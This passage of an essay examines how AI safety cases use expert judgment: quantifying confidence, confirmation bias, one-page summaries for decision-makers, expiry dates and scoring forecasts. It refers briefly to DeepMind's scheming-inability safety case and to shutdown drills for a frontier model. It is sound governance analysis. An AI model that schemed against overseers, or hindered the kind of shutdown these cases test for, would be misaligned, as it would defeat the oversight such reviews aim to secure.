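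Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA are more critical. They examined 12 methods for quantifying confidence and found that all of them could give implausible results. In one method, when confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9 to 0.01 percent, confidence in safety fell only from 90 to 86 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would never reach this calculation, because reviewers would already have rejected an argument with a nearly worthless list of hazards. This reply works for extreme cases, but less well for a claim that reviewers accepted without much conviction, since averaging it with many strong claims can still hide its weakness.

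Most practitioners are also skeptical of quantitative methods. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* By Barrett and colleagues' count, 13 had negative views of these methods and one had a positive view.

Verbal judgments can also be misunderstood. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical estimates of risk while engineers had serious concerns, not expressed as numbers, about seals in cold weather. These examples don't settle whether judgments should be expressed in words or numbers, but a board that receives only words will probably assign its own numbers to them, and each member may choose a different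 one.

Numbers are most useful for comparisons. In the seven-day example, Barrett and colleagues calculated that refuting the doubt about detecting new attacks would raise overall confidence from 17 to 25 percent, while refuting the doubt about obeying the shutdown procedure would raise it only to 20 percent. The team should probably look into detection first, even though nobody should believe the 17 percent figure itself. Numbers for the lowest-level claims can also be checked later. Somebody can compare "90 of 100 orders" with what happened, which is impossible for "83 percent confident that the system is acceptably safe". A developer should therefore publish the elicited numbers for individual claims and use the total to compare versions of the case, but not present it as the main result.

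### Confirmation bias

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Barrett and colleagues accept that writing a safety case is motivated reasoning. If the developer runs the expert panel itself, this bias can affect an elicited estimate more than it can affect a test result.

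The response in Assurance 2.0 is to make people argue the other side. Bloomfield and Rushby call for an active search for defeaters, and for counter-cases. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) adds that its way of weighing evidence treats a claim and its opposite symmetrically, so the assessor has to consider how the evidence might disprove the claim. Barrett and colleagues compare the arrangement to a trial, in which the biases of prosecution and defense roughly cancel out.

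The comparison with a court is generous to safety case review. A court has a judge with no stake in the verdict, and the defense can demand to see the evidence. Opposing biases cancel only if the two sides are about equally strong, and the reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case worked one day a week from public documents.

There is some evidence that the remedy helps. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defense system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. A participant attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no desire to confirm that the system was safe. In the lawsuit experiment, students lost most of their bias when they listed the weaknesses of their own side's case. But defeaters must also be resolved once they are found, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out about the ones DeepMind listed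 and left open. In Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported, including the top-level claim.

The easiest way to build a counter-case against an elicited claim is to use the panel's own answers. Someone outside the team can take the least favorable credible estimates, together with the dissenters' reasons, and check whether the top claim still holds. They should also count how many leaf claims rest on the same panel. If twelve do, one shared mistake could invalidate all twelve, and a reader could not see this from twelve separate entries marked "minor doubt".

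### One page for the decision-maker

Executives will rarely read the whole case. Barrett and colleagues propose a one-page chart that rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. Such a chart is quick to read, but four ratings can hide the one claim that matters, and experts who all read the same report will score well on agreement. A few sentences about the weakest claims would be more useful:

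> You are deciding whether to release the model to 200 vetted customers for six months. The safety case depends on staff taking the model offline within a day of being ordered to, and we don't have data that settle whether they can. Eight experts expect staff to meet that deadline for about 90 of 100 orders and miss it for 10. Their first estimates of the number missed ranged from 2 to 45. One expert believes the night shift lacks the password, but we have not checked. The independent assessor would delay the release until after five unannounced drills. We disagree because the first customers will have no access to the model's hacking tools. Two late shutdowns in those drills would overturn our claim. The judgment expires on June 30.

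A sensible reader will ask why nobody has checked the password, and send the page back.

The page gives both the 90 successes and the 10 failures so that the framing doesn't sway the reader. Barrett and colleagues would give only the failures, since favorable wording can encourage risk-taking. But giving only the failures biases the reader toward caution, and both numbers fit on one line.

Evaluators can attach a sentencing statement (Bloomfield and Rushby's term) to the safety case, setting out their understanding of the system and its problems, their assessment of the case, and their decision. In the version Barrett and colleagues sketch, evaluators also say which doubts they explored and what evidence could prove them wrong. Before anyone relies on the statement, people who did not write it should test it by asking a few readers to name the weakest claim and the expiry date from memory.

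### When the judgment expires

Each elicited entry needs an expiry date and triggers that end it early, such as a score on a named test or the removal of a safeguard, because events can make an estimate obsolete long before that date. For example, biosecurity experts' forecasts that AI would match top virologists only after 2030 were out of date before they were published.

Experts also have less to predict when approvals are short. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that flight tests might provide 1,000 flights, while one family of Airbus aircraft had made over 150 million by 2019. No regulator could predict that far ahead from the tests. But a regulator can approve the first six months with a small fleet, then use that experience to support the next six months with a larger one. Under a worst-case calculation they cite, an assessor who is at least 90 percent sure that the design has no dangerous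 faults can make useful predictions for up to about ten times as long as the failure-free experience so far.

The staged approach suits AI better than the arithmetic, since few people would be 90 percent sure that a large neural network has no dangerous faults. Also, experience carries over only while the model and its users stay much the same.

### Scoring the experts afterwards

Once an outcome is known, the analyst should score everyone who predicted it. For a yes-or-no question, a simple score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If staff complete the next unannounced shutdown in time, an expert who gave that a 90 percent chance scores 0.01, and one who gave it 40 percent scores 0.36. After 20 or 30 such questions, the differences between experts' scores start to become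 informative. The questions can also serve as seed questions for the next panel, which are badly lacking in frontier AI, if the analyst withholds the results until that panel has answered.

Some forecasts will become hard or impossible to score. If the dissenter's warning leads the developer to give the night shift the password, the next night drill will probably succeed, and the dissenter will look wrong even though the warning prompted the fix. The analyst should therefore record what changed after each forecast and, where possible, run one drill before the developer fixes the problem. Forecasts about a release that never happens have no outcome to score. Most forecasts of catastrophe will hopefully have none either, so the panel should also predict smaller events on the way to one, such as how many customers will get past a safeguard in the first month.

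The developer learns the outcomes of most forecasts first and may prefer not to publish them. The independent assessor should hold a dated copy of every forecast from the day the panel finishes, and have a right to see the outcomes.
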